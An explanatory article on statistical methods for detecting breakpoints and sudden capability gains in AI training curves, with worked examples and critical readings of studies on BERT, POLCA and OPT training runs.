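# Statistical models for tracking AI training progress and sudden capability gains

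## Training curves, breakpoints and the models that look for them

Developers train a language model by repeatedly feeding it text, measuring how badly it predicts each next word (this error is the loss), and adjusting its parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The loss usually falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Sometimes, though, it drops within a short stretch, or a test score that stayed near zero for most of the run rises sharply. Changepoint detection is a set of statistical methods for judging whether something in the model changed at that point or chance alone could explain the shift. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022), a textbook chapter that supplies much of the theory below, dates the subject to at least 1954.

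In AI research, people look for breakpoints in three kinds of series. The first comes from a single training run, during which developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and score each one. This can yield thousands of measurements, but neighbouring scores tend to be similar because each checkpoint develops from the one before it. The second kind plots released models' scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) against release date. These series are much shorter. Many analysts keep only the models that set a new best score, which gives a frontier series that can never go down. The third kind counts failures outside the laboratory, such as crashes, complaints or news reports of harm, often as a running total. This total can never go down either, and how steeply it rises depends partly on exposure, the amount of use over which failures could occur.

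A breakpoint is a time (or a scale, such as model size) at which the parameters of a fitted curve change. If a score stays around 10 for months and then jumps to around 15 and stays there, the series has a level shift. If the score was rising by one point a month and starts rising by two, without a jump, the series has a slope change. A capability that arrives suddenly should produce a level shift, while a general speed-up in AI progress should produce a slope change.

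In *MATH337*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, Romano (2024) distinguishes offline from online analysis. Offline analysis uses the finished series to locate its breaks accurately. Online analysis tests each point as it arrives, to detect a break quickly. An online method has to keep false alarms rare over a long sequence of tests, and it has no access to later data.

*Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) presents an online method for detecting unannounced task changes in the data stream a neural network is learning from. The algorithm keeps a checkpoint from some steps back, uses that frozen copy to predict all the data that have arrived since, and tests whether the mean and variance of the prediction scores changed within that window. The test assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed.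 Freezing the copy helps with independence because the predictor stays the same while the data vary. An ordinary training curve lacks this safeguard because the model changes from point to point. To cap the overall probability of a false alarm, the algorithm gives each successive test a smaller share of a fixed limit. If the limit is 5% and each share is 99% of the last, the first test's share is 0.05%.

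### Lines with a hinge

The simplest model of a slope change is segmented regression, also known as broken-line regression. With one breakpoint τ it reads

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + noise.

Before τ the last term is zero and the line has slope b. After τ the term grows by c per unit of time, so the slope becomes b + c. The two lines meet at τ because the term starts from zero there. An analyst who wants to allow a jump as well adds a further term that is 0 before τ and some constant d after it. More hinges give more breaks: *Advances in Kth nearest-neighbour clutter removal* (2023) writes the general model with one such term per breakpoint, and lists epidemiology, toxicology and ecology among its usual homes, fields where people look for the threshold at which an effect sets in. (A smoothed hinge on logarithmic axes gives the broken power law, which has its own section below.)

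If τ is known, this is ordinary linear regression. If it is unknown, fitting is harder because the squared error is no longer a simple function of the parameters. One can try every possible τ. The standard shortcut, which Muggeo published in 2003, starts from a guess. As *Classification of abrupt changes along viewing profiles of scientific articles* (2020) describes it, the method adds a temporary term to the regression that allows a gap between the two lines at the guessed point, divides the size of the gap by the change in slope, and moves the guess by that amount. It repeats this until the gap closes. The user must choose the number of breakpoints beforehand.

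Least squares in this form assumes that the noise is independent across points and has the same variance throughout. The usual standard errors depend on both assumptions.

### Paying for each break

When nobody knows the number of breaks, fit alone cannot settle it. Each extra break lets the model follow the data more closely, until every point sits in a segment of its own and the error is zero. The usual remedy is to charge for breaks. The analyst chooses the segmentation that minimises

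(sum of the costs of all segments) + β × (number of breaks),

where β is a fixed penalty. For level shifts in normal noise of known variance σ², the cost of a segment is the sum of squared distances from the segment's own mean, divided by σ².

A long series has too many possible segmentations to check individually, because the number doubles with every new point, but the best one can be computed recursively. Let F(s) be the lowest total cost for the first s points. If the last segment begins just after point t, the points up to t should themselves have the best possible segmentation. So F(s) is the smallest value, over all t before s, of F(t) plus the cost of the segment from t + 1 to s plus β. Working forward from the first point gives the exact optimum in a number of steps that grows with the square of the series length.

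Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, made this faster with PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). At each point s, the algorithm drops any candidate t for which placing the last break at t gives a higher total than the best solution F(s), even before adding the penalty for a further break. Such a t can never again be the best place for the last break, so the answer is still the exact minimum. Running time grows in proportion to the length of the data if breaks keep appearing as the series gets longer. If breaks are rare, the algorithm drops few candidates and saves less time. Older greedy methods split the series at the best place, then split the pieces, and cannot undo an early mistake. In one of Romano's simulations, with true shifts at points 100, 200 and 300, the greedy method added a false break at 136 while the exact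 search did not.

PELT requires that each segment can be fitted and scored independently of its neighbours. This holds for level shifts and for sloped lines that may jump at the break, but not for hinged lines, because each new line has to start where the old one stopped. An analyst who wants joined slopes therefore needs a different algorithm. PELT's default setting fits level shifts to a rising curve even if the data contain none.

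The penalty usually comes from one of two general scores for comparing models. With k fitted parameters, n data points and a maximised likelihood L (the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model), the Akaike information criterion is AIC = 2k − 2·ln L and the Bayesian information criterion is BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L. Lower scores are better. A new level shift brings two parameters, its date and the new mean, so each break adds 4 to the AIC penalty and 2·ln n to the BIC penalty. The BIC figure is about 4.2 at eight points and 13.8 at a thousand. AIC is designed for good prediction and, as Romano notes, tends to find too many breaks as series get longer, while BIC settles on the right number if the model's assumptions hold. He also describes a modified BIC that adds roughly 3·ln n per break.

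All of this takes σ² as given. If an analyst sets it too low, every apparent gain in fit is inflated and the analyst finds breaks in noise, while setting it too high means missing real breaks. For example, Romano missed real breaks by running PELT with a variance of 1 on DNA measurements that vary far less than that, and it returned none.

### A false break in eight numbers

Suppose a test score is 10, 11, 9, 10, 15, 16, 14, 15 at eight successive checkpoints, and the noise variance is 1. The overall mean is 12.5, and the total squared error around it is 54. Splitting the series after the fourth checkpoint gives two halves with means of 10 and 15 and a total squared error of 4. The split reduces the error by 50, which is more than the BIC penalty of 2·ln 8, about 4.2, so keeping the break is the right choice.

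The same rule also finds a break in a score that climbs by exactly one point at each checkpoint, from 10 to 17. The squared error around the overall mean of 13.5 is 42. Splitting the series in the middle reduces the error to 10. That reduction of 32 again exceeds the penalty of about 4.2, so the rule accepts the break, even though the score rose no faster there than anywhere else. An exact search does worse, because it selects two breaks. They reduce the error to 4.5, for a total of 12.8 including penalties, compared with 14.2 for one break. Three different placements of the two breaks tie for best, so the dates in the output mean nothing.

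| Squared error left by each fit | 10, 11, 9, 10, 15, 16, 14, 15 | 10, 11, 12, … 17 |
|---|---|---|
| One constant level | 54 | 42 |
| One level shift | 4 | 10 |
| Two level shifts | 3 | 4.5 |
| Straight line, no break | 19.6 | 0 |

The method finds a false break in the climbing series because its only candidates are flat lines and steps, and a step fits a steady climb better than a flat line does. Raising the penalty doesn't solve this, because β would have to exceed 32 to reject the false break, and the method would then also reject a genuine shift of four noise standard deviations in the middle of eight points. If a straight line is added to the candidates, BIC easily picks the right model for both series. It favors the shift in the first (10.2 against 23.8 for the line) and the line in the second (4.2 against 16.2 for the shift). The residuals from the step fit would also have revealed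 the mistake. In the climbing series they run −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and then repeat, a sawtooth that independent noise would rarely produce.

Most curves of AI progress rise, so the first thing to check in any claim that an algorithm found a jump is whether the analyst also tested a model of smooth growth.

### Hidden states

A hidden Markov model represents abrupt change as a switch between K states that are not observed directly. The system is in one state at each time t, and it moves from state i to state j at the next step with a fixed probability A_ij, whatever happened earlier. While the system is in state k, the measurements come from that state's distribution, commonly a normal one with mean μ_k and variance σ_k². The fitting procedure estimates the transition probabilities, means and variances together, then finds the sequence of states that best explains the data. Breakpoints are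 the times when that sequence switches from one state to another.

Unlike a penalised segmentation, a hidden Markov model can return to an earlier state. If a run slips into a bad phase, recovers and slips again, the model can assign both bad phases to one state and pool their data, whereas PELT would estimate each segment separately. But the hidden Markov model makes stronger assumptions. It assumes that successive measurements are independent given the state, and that the chance of leaving a state is the same however long the run has been in it. A state with a 95% chance of continuing at each step therefore lasts 20 steps on average, and many visits are much shorter.

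The analyst also has to choose K, the number of states. For a single measured quantity with normal noise, two states need 7 parameters and five states need 34, so AIC and BIC can select very different numbers of states. Unless the model allows a trend within states, it still fits a steady climb as a series of steps, with each state covering a band of values.

### A date chosen by looking

Even if the list of candidate curves is right, testing a date chosen in advance, such as the day a laboratory changed its training data, is different from testing the date at which the curve seems to bend most.

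For a level shift the usual test statistic compares the means on either side of τ. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz write it as

LR(τ) = [τ(n − τ)/n] × (difference of the two means)² / σ²,

which is exactly the saving in squared error from the example above, 50 for the first series and 32 for the second. If nothing changed and τ was fixed beforehand, this quantity exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. But a search reports the largest value over all possible τ, and the largest of many chance values is bigger than a typical one. The textbook theory for adding one parameter to a model breaks down too, because under "no change" the date τ has no meaning and drops out of the model altogether.

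A safe correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of dates tried. With eight points there are seven possible dates, and the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to about 7.2. For long series, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that a threshold of 2·ln n pushes the chance of a false break towards zero, which is one justification for the BIC penalty. With only eight points, however, the same bound allows a false-alarm rate of up to 29%. These corrections are somewhat too strict in general, because neighbouring dates split the data almost identically and their statistics rise and fall together. In practice, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz therefore recommend simulation, which means generating many series without a break, running the whole search on each, and setting the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. Choosing a date by eye from a chart and then testing it is also a search, even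 if the software tests only that date.

False breaks cluster near the two ends of a series, where one of the means is estimated from only a few points. Real changes are also hardest to detect there, which makes it difficult to tell whether progress has *recently* sped up. Requiring a minimum segment length helps. In a test for a joint change in mean and variance on 1,000 points, requiring at least ten points on each side of the break lowered the 5% significance threshold from 17.3 to 13.5.

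The estimated size of a detected break also tends to be too large. In simulations with 100 points and a true shift of half a noise standard deviation, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz detected the shift about half the time and overestimated its size by 62%. The test detects a shift only when chance has exaggerated the difference, and the search then picks the date that exaggerates it most. With 400 points, the overestimate fell to 7.4%. More data make a shift easier to detect (one half as large needs about four times as many points) but do little to improve the estimate of its date, whose accuracy depends mainly on the shift's size relative to the noise.

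Slope changes are harder to date than level shifts. The old and new trend lines have barely separated just after the change, so moving the breakpoint τ slightly hardly alters the fit. Fitting one breakpoint to data with two can also place it where nothing changed. In the chapter's example, the slope changes at points 400 and 600, but the best single breakpoint falls at 500, even with noise-free data. Fitting one breakpoint to a trend that sped up in two stages would likewise give a precise-looking date between them.

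Analysts usually estimate the uncertainty in a breakpoint's date with the bootstrap. They draw a new data set of the same size from the original, with some points repeated and others missing, refit the model, record the breakpoint, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting dates serve as an interval. Each refit has to include the search for τ, because holding the date fixed would hide the uncertainty being measured. If neighbouring points depend on each other, resampling them one by one destroys that dependence, so analysts usually resample whole blocks instead. The interval assumes that a break exists. To test that assumption, analysts use simulations from the model without a break.

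### Noise with a memory

Every formula so far assumes that the noise is independent from point to point. In measurements of AI systems it often isn't, because each checkpoint is trained further from the previous one, and successive releases from one company share data and methods. When the noise is positively autocorrelated, a point above the line tends to have neighbours above the line, and a run of such points looks just like a small level shift.

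The damage can be calculated in the simplest case, AR(1) noise, where each error equals ρ times the previous error plus a fresh random part. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that the variance of a segment mean then grows by a factor of about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) when the segment is long. This factor is 3 at ρ = 0.5 and 9 at ρ = 0.8, and the threshold for LR must rise by the same factor to keep the false-alarm rate unchanged. A popular way of estimating σ², from the differences between neighbouring points, also inflates the statistic, because neighbours that move together differ little and the estimate comes out too low. At ρ = 0.5 the estimate is half the true variance, so the two errors together multiply a typical chance value of the statistic by six.

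In Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's simulations, the ordinary test with its threshold raised to match the autocorrelation did almost as well as one built for correlated noise until ρ reached about 0.7. Setting that threshold requires knowing ρ, which is difficult. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) describes two approaches, putting the autocorrelation into the changepoint model or filtering it out of the series first, and both need an estimate of it. But an undetected level shift makes a series look autocorrelated, since all the points after the shift lie on the same side of the overall mean. Estimates of the autocorrelation are therefore less accurate unless the locations of the breaks, which the test is meant to find, are already known.

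Overestimating autocorrelation can make a detector miss real changes, so assuming a high value is not a safe default. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) applied an online detector built for autocorrelated noise to series with independent noise. The stronger the assumed autocorrelation, the fewer real changes the detector found, and for the smallest shifts the detection rate fell almost to zero even at moderate settings.

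Sometimes the underlying level wanders too. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) models the mean as a random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus a random step, with occasional abrupt jumps and AR(1) noise added. A random walk has no tendency to return to where it started, so it can produce convincing trends and bends that have no underlying cause. The paper compares several methods on about 4,000 measurements of rock taken as a probe descended a borehole, where real jumps mark the boundaries between strata. A standard method that assumes flat segments and independent noise found far too many breaks. Raising the penalty to allow for autocorrelation reduced the number, but it was still too high. Only the model that allowed for both autocorrelation and drift gave a plausible set of boundaries.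 PELT cannot fit that model because the correlated noise makes neighbouring segments dependent, so the paper introduces a new exact algorithm.

### Why running totals mislead

Plotting a running total turns independent data into a random walk around a line. If the number of incidents each month varies independently around a constant average with variance σ², the total after t months has variance t·σ², so the errors grow with time. The errors are also correlated, because a month with unusually many incidents raises every later total by the same amount. The correlation between the errors in month s and a later month t is √(s/t), which is 0.95 for months 90 and 100. A hundred monthly totals therefore hold far less independent information about the line than a hundred separate readings would.

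Suppose twelve monthly counts are 5, 1, 3, 5, 1, 3, 4, 8, 3, 6, 2 and 7, and we want to know whether the rate changed after month six, a date fixed in advance. The first half averages 3 a month and the second half 5. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz give a version of the test for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant rate. The test statistic for these counts is 3.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so a constant rate of four a month could well have produced them.

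The cumulative counts are 5, 6, 9, 14, 15, 18, 22, 30, 33, 39, 41 and 48. A straight line fitted to these totals leaves a squared error of 52.7. A hinge at month six leaves 14.1, with a slope of 2.8 incidents a month before it and 4.9 after. The ordinary regression test for the extra slope, which treats the twelve totals as independent, gives an F statistic of 24.6, where 5.1 would be enough for the 5% level. The nominal probability of so large a value by chance is below one in a thousand. The data and the date are the same as before, so all the extra confidence comes from adding up the counts, which smooths the points and makes the test greatly underestimate the noise. Searching over dates would make the overconfidence worse.

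Epidemiologists have measured the effect on a larger scale. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 39-week epidemics, 500 at each of three levels of measurement noise, and fitted the same model to the weekly cases and to the running totals. Both fits gave about the right average estimate of how fast the disease spreads, but with running totals, intervals that should have contained the true value 99% of the time did so only about 25% of the time. The fitted curves still passed so close to the data that nothing looked wrong.

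Published work on the West African Ebola epidemic shows the same pattern. In *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of that work, the median interval was about 85% narrower for models fitted to cumulative counts than for models fitted to weekly or similar figures. The comparison covers only 16 estimates, from different models by different teams, so the choice of data may not explain the whole gap, but the simulations give good reason to think it explains much of it. To avoid the problem, King and colleagues recommend, as their first principle, fitting the raw counts for each period and never the cumulative counts.

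## Sudden loss drops in one language model's training run

A masked language model is trained to predict hidden words in a passage using the words on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia and a collection of books to find out when it learns grammar. They did this three times, from different random starting points. Each time, the loss fell steeply between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000 (a step is one update of the parameters) and then levelled off.

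To see what the model was learning during this drop, Chen and colleagues scored the checkpoints on two further measures. One is based on BERT's attention heads, small components that determine how much information the model draws from each of the other words when it processes a given word. Some heads come to specialise in a single grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and they measured it on 1,000 newspaper articles with known grammatical links. For each type of link, they picked the head whose strongest attention matched it most often, then recorded the share of all links that these heads identified correctly.

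The other measure is BLiMP, a test of English grammar with 67 categories of 1,000 sentence pairs each. In each pair, one sentence is acceptable ("These patients do respect themselves") and the other breaks a rule ("These patients do respect himself"). The model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

### Finding the sharpest bend

To date a change in a score f, Chen and colleagues take the step t that maximises

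[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where Δ is a distance they choose beforehand. The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps and the second is the gain over the last Δ steps, so the difference is largest where the curve bends upwards most sharply. (For a loss, which falls, the sign has to be flipped. As printed, the formula gives the point where a drop levels off.) If there is no checkpoint at the required distance, they estimate the value from neighbouring ones.

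The answer depends on Δ. Suppose a model has these scores, in per cent:

| Step (thousands) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 50 | 50 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 57 | 60 | 63 | 66 | 69 |

The score jumps by 4 points just after step 2,000, and a steady climb begins at step 7,000. With Δ = 1,000, the statistic is 4 at the jump and 3 at the start of the climb, so the estimated break is at step 2,000. With Δ = 2,000, it is still 4 at the jump but 6 at the start of the climb, so the estimated break is at step 7,000.

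Checkpoint spacing also affects where the break appears. If the developers had saved only every fourth checkpoint, they would have the scores 50, 54, 57 and 69. Filling the gaps with straight lines puts the break at step 8,000 for both values of Δ. The jump then looks like a gradual climb that starts a thousand steps later than it really did.

The statistic also returns a break when there isn't one, because it finds the sharpest upward bend without testing whether that bend is a real break. For example, the trendless scores 50, 51, 49, 50, 51, 50 have their sharpest upward bend at the third checkpoint, with a value of 3, the same as the real start of the climb above. The formula adds three readings with weights of 1, −2 and 1, so independent noise gives the result six times the variance of a single reading. Even without noise, the statistic would return a break about 21% of the way up a smooth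 S-shaped (logistic) curve, where the upward bend is sharpest.

### Structure first, then grammar

In Chen and colleagues' runs, the attention measure spiked as the loss began to fall steeply, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The abrupt change in the BLiMP score came during this second part of the drop, so the single drop in the loss curve included at least two separate events.

The researchers checked two ways in which their measurements could have created the jumps. A right-or-wrong score can jump even when the underlying probability rises smoothly, so they replaced both scores with continuous versions, such as the relative probability of the acceptable sentence. Both rises stayed sharp. They also stayed sharp when the researchers plotted them against how far the parameters had moved instead of the number of training steps, so larger optimiser updates are unlikely to explain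 them.

MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT models, partly replicates these results. Five of its training runs include intermediate checkpoints, and in those runs the attention and BLiMP scores also rise early, within the first 20,000 steps. But the checkpoints are too far apart to time the attention spike or show a clear break in BLiMP, so they cannot confirm the order of the two changes.

Even a reliable order would be weak evidence that the attention structure produces the grammar, since many things improve early in training. The finished MultiBERTs give no support for a link either. Across all 25, which differ in their random starting points, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the attention measure and either the loss or the BLiMP score. (The R² values they report, −2,821 and −317, can't be squared correlations, which are never negative, so it is hard to say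 what they measure.)

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they interfered with the structure. They added a term to the loss equal to a constant λ times the attention between grammatically linked words. With a positive λ, training penalises this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ encourages it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs each:

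| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Under constant suppression, neither the attention spike nor the BLiMP break clearly appeared. The paper concludes that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. This seems too strong, because the suppressed model scored 0.67, which is well above chance and preserves about 70% of the normal model's advantage over it. The paper also acknowledges that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost.

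The third row of the table is good evidence that the penalty didn't just make the model worse at everything, because encouraging the structure worsened the loss even more but left the BLiMP score intact. The penalty may, as the paper says, also have affected something closely tied to the structure. But when the researchers moved the attention spike to other times by temporarily suppressing it, the grammar break still came after it.

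The suppressed runs had their own break, a drop in the loss at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy that relies on more distant words. Lifting the penalty well before this break did no harm, and lifting it at step 3,000 helped slightly, though the advantage faded with longer training. Lifting it during the break produced the worst models, even compared with lifting it afterwards.

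### Many jumps, one smooth curve

After that early break, the suppressed model's loss declined smoothly, but its abilities did not improve smoothly. Chen and colleagues tested how well it predicted a hidden word from passages of different lengths. Performance rose suddenly for the longest passages first, then for shorter and shorter ones. In the normal model, all lengths seemed to improve together, but this may only be because the checkpoints were further apart at that stage of training.

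Michaud and colleagues proposed a general explanation in 2023, called the quantisation model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. In their description, a network learns discrete units of ability, each of which may arrive abruptly. Some units are needed far more often than others to predict text, so they contribute very different amounts to the loss, and the total loss can fall smoothly.

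A simple example shows how many sudden drops can add up to a smooth loss curve. Suppose text requires the kth most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1/k², every use of a missing skill adds the same amount to the loss, and the model learns the skills from most to least common. After n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + …, which is close to 1/n, a smooth power law. The first skill removes about 61% of the loss these skills account for, the tenth 0.6% and the hundredth 0.006%. The model learns each skill in a single step, but only the first few drops would be noticeable in the total loss.

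It is therefore hard to tell from a smooth loss curve whether individual abilities arrive suddenly, or from a sharp jump how the underlying parts developed. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads each developed gradually but together produced a sharp transition.

### Splitting the loss with POLCA

If the total hides the breaks, one remedy is to take it apart. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by example and also by the direction in which the parameters move. A model with nine million parameters is a point in a space with nine million dimensions, and training moves that point. Movement in one direction may improve one skill while movement in another improves a different one. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), has five steps:

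1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss curves most strongly, leaving out directions already chosen. (This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.)
2. For each example, direction and pair of neighbouring checkpoints, multiply the slope of the example's loss along that direction by the distance the model moved along it, and add a correction for curvature. If the slope is −0.5 and the model moved by 0.1, that direction accounts for a change of about −0.05. Adding up these changes gives one curve per example and direction.
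3. Discard directions along which the average loss rises over the run. For each remaining direction, discard the examples whose loss along it rises.
4. Separately for each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes, and set aside those that fit no group.
5. Apply Chen and colleagues' break statistic to each curve. A group has a "hidden breakthrough" if its average break date falls after the total loss has flattened.

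The first test used a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. The researchers knew which digits of each answer required a carry, so they could check the groups against this. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered their positions (thousands, hundreds and so on) but not whether they required a carry. In the best of these groups, only 51% of the digits involved a carry. In POLCA's best group, 97% did, and the group contained 74% of the relevant carries.

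The comparison favored POLCA, because 97% is its best result among groups from up to 50 directions, while the ordinary loss curves gave only two groups. But each group had at least 150 members, so luck is unlikely to explain one that pure. Splitting by direction seems to matter more than which directions are used, because randomly chosen directions still produced a group with 90% carries.

The directions mattered much more for hidden breakthroughs. With a cutoff at step 1,000, Kangaslahti and colleagues found hidden breakthroughs in 36% of POLCA's groups, 3% of the groups from random directions and none of the groups from ordinary loss curves. These counts may include noise, because the break statistic returns a date for every curve. If a group's curves were pure noise over the 10,000-step run, their sharpest bends would fall at random, at step 5,000 on average, and the group would count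 as a hidden breakthrough. The low figure for random directions makes it less likely that noise explains the result, but the definition should also require a minimum bend size.

The second test used a larger model, with 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the filter, and 22 of those had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of commas after a parenthetical phrase, and another consisted of repeated line breaks. Along one direction, phrases that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from similar-looking phrases that don't, such as items in a list.

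Nobody knows the correct groups here, so the validation is weaker. Software tagged each word with its part of speech and described each group by the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of it. The researchers then read the ten most typical examples and chose a label that fitted both the tags and the examples. Labeling a group after looking at it can make it seem more coherent than it is. The researchers also ran no experiment like the suppression experiment on BERT to show that a given skill depends on a given direction. The method also takes a lot of computing resources, because it needs the curvature of the loss and very frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the arithmetic test). Kangaslahti and colleagues have so far applied it only to small models.

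### Where grammar scores go wrong

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) split BLiMP into its 67 categories to study one training run of OPT, a model design from Meta that predicts each next word from the preceding ones. They trained the model on 100 million words and ran standard changepoint methods on the results.

At each checkpoint, the researchers compared the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per word) on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each category. In 34 categories, the grammatical sentences had lower perplexity both early and late in the run. In nine, they had higher perplexity early but lower perplexity late. In the other 24, they had higher perplexity in both periods. The abstract reports failure in "nearly one-third" of the categories, but 24 of 67 is 36%, and the share is still 34% if one category that recovered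 by the last few checkpoints isn't counted as a failure.

These failures may not be permanent, because the last checkpoint, at step 30,800, came while the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was still rising towards its planned peak. The measure also adds up the perplexities of all the sentences before comparing them, so a few very improbable grammatical sentences can make a category count as wrong even if the model ranks most of its pairs correctly.

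Manna and colleagues used two methods to estimate when the two kinds of sentence separated, and the estimates often differ widely. The first, which they call CUSUM, picks the split with the largest difference between the average before and the average after. It omits the standard test's factor τ(n − τ)/n, so it is even more prone than that test to false breaks near the ends of the series. The second, from the Python changepoint detection library ruptures, looks for any change in the distribution of the values.

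| Pattern | Categories | Average date, CUSUM | Average date, ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong, then right | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong throughout | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The paper infers a critical phase of learning that culminates at around steps 5,000 to 7,000. The individual CUSUM dates do not support this for the categories that stayed wrong. Their average is step 5,542, but 18 of the 24 dates fall at step 2,300 or earlier and the other six at 7,650 or later, so none is close to the average. The ruptures dates do fall between steps 3,450 and 9,750, but they take only five distinct values across all 67 categories, which suggests that the search covered only a few checkpoints.

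Manna and colleagues preferred CUSUM because it separated the three patterns more clearly, and they report a significant difference between the patterns' dates (p = 0.0006). Some of that difference follows from their method, because they defined the patterns by the early and late values of the same curves they then dated. The best support for an early phase comes from the model's weights, whose statistics began to differ between layers at around steps 4,000 to 6,000. A single run can't show whether another random starting point would give the same timing.

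They suggest that the model fails because it first learns which words tend to follow each other, and these pairs sometimes favour the wrong sentence. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but "is about" occurs 649 times as often as "is irritating" in a large collection of American English. After setting aside categories with little separation or badly matched sentences, they judged that word pairs predicted the model's preference in 12 of the 14 categories it got wrong and all 30 it got right. They made these judgements by inspection, knowing the outcomes, and planned a proper test with a model built only from word pairs. Their explanation is plausible because other research that Barez and colleagues review also finds that language models learn the statistics of short word sequences before more complex structure.

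### Other ways to detect a transition

The crudest method in Barez and colleagues' survey is to look for a bump in the slope of the total loss, which reveals only the largest transitions. A score designed for one ability is more sensitive. For instance, researchers measure how much a model benefits from a longer context by subtracting its loss at the 50th token (a word or piece of a word) of a passage from its loss at the 500th. In one group of models, this score changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the total loss showed only a small bump. The models formed induction heads in the same window. These are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed it last time.

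Researchers can get even finer detail by plotting a separate learning curve for every token. One study in the survey tracked a million tokens across five training runs and found that the loss of individual tokens rose and fell suddenly at consistent points in different runs. Researchers can also use a hidden Markov model to divide a run into phases based on many measurements of it.

Measurements of a model's internals sometimes change well before its behaviour does. In experiments on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), small models memorise their training examples early, stay near chance on new ones for a long time, and then improve sharply. Researchers worked out how the finished model did the sums and built a measure of that mechanism. The measure had risen gradually throughout the plateau, but they needed the finished model to know what to measure. Barez and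 colleagues, whose co-author Naomi Saphra also worked on the BERT and POLCA studies, note that nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective.

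## Comparing repeated training runs with hidden-state models

A break in one training run may come from the recipe (the model's design, data and training settings) or from chance. The random part usually depends on a seed, a number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. If developers repeat the run with other seeds and the break returns every time, it probably comes from the recipe. But a break that appears in all of three runs could still be absent for up to 63% of seeds, at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 26% if the break appears in all of ten runs, and to 7% if it appears in all of forty.

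Events can also occur in the same order across seeds but at different training steps. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports the same three phases in the same order for every seed, although the last phase began at somewhat different steps. The stage boundaries in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also shifted slightly between seeds.

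### One model for forty runs

*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared many runs at once by fitting a single hidden Markov model to all of them, so every run shares the same list of hidden states. A network has far too many weights to model directly, so the paper reduced each checkpoint to 14 statistics. Nine describe how the parameters are spread out: the mean, median and variance of the weights, the same three for the biases (constants that each layer adds), the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the L2 norm (the distance from zero) and the ratio of the two norms. The other five describe what the layers do to their inputs, for example how strongly a weight matrix can stretch a vector.

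Hu and colleagues rescaled each statistic within each run to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They fitted the models with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates how likely each checkpoint is to belong to each state, uses those probabilities to update the states' means, covariances and transition probabilities, and repeats until the fit stops improving. They fitted models with different numbers of states to 80% of the runs and kept the one with the lowest BIC on the other 20%.

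The result is a map in which each state is a point, and an arrow joins two states if at least one run moved from the first to the second. Each arrow's label lists the three statistics that most influence the assignment to the new state and how much the average of each one changes.

### States that only some seeds visit

One task was addition modulo 113, which shows grokking, a late and sharp improvement. All 40 runs started in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. Some moved there directly, while others went through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2. Of the three runs examined closely in the paper, the one with the longest path generalised last. The L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct path, compared with 0.59 for state 2 and 2.08 for state 5.

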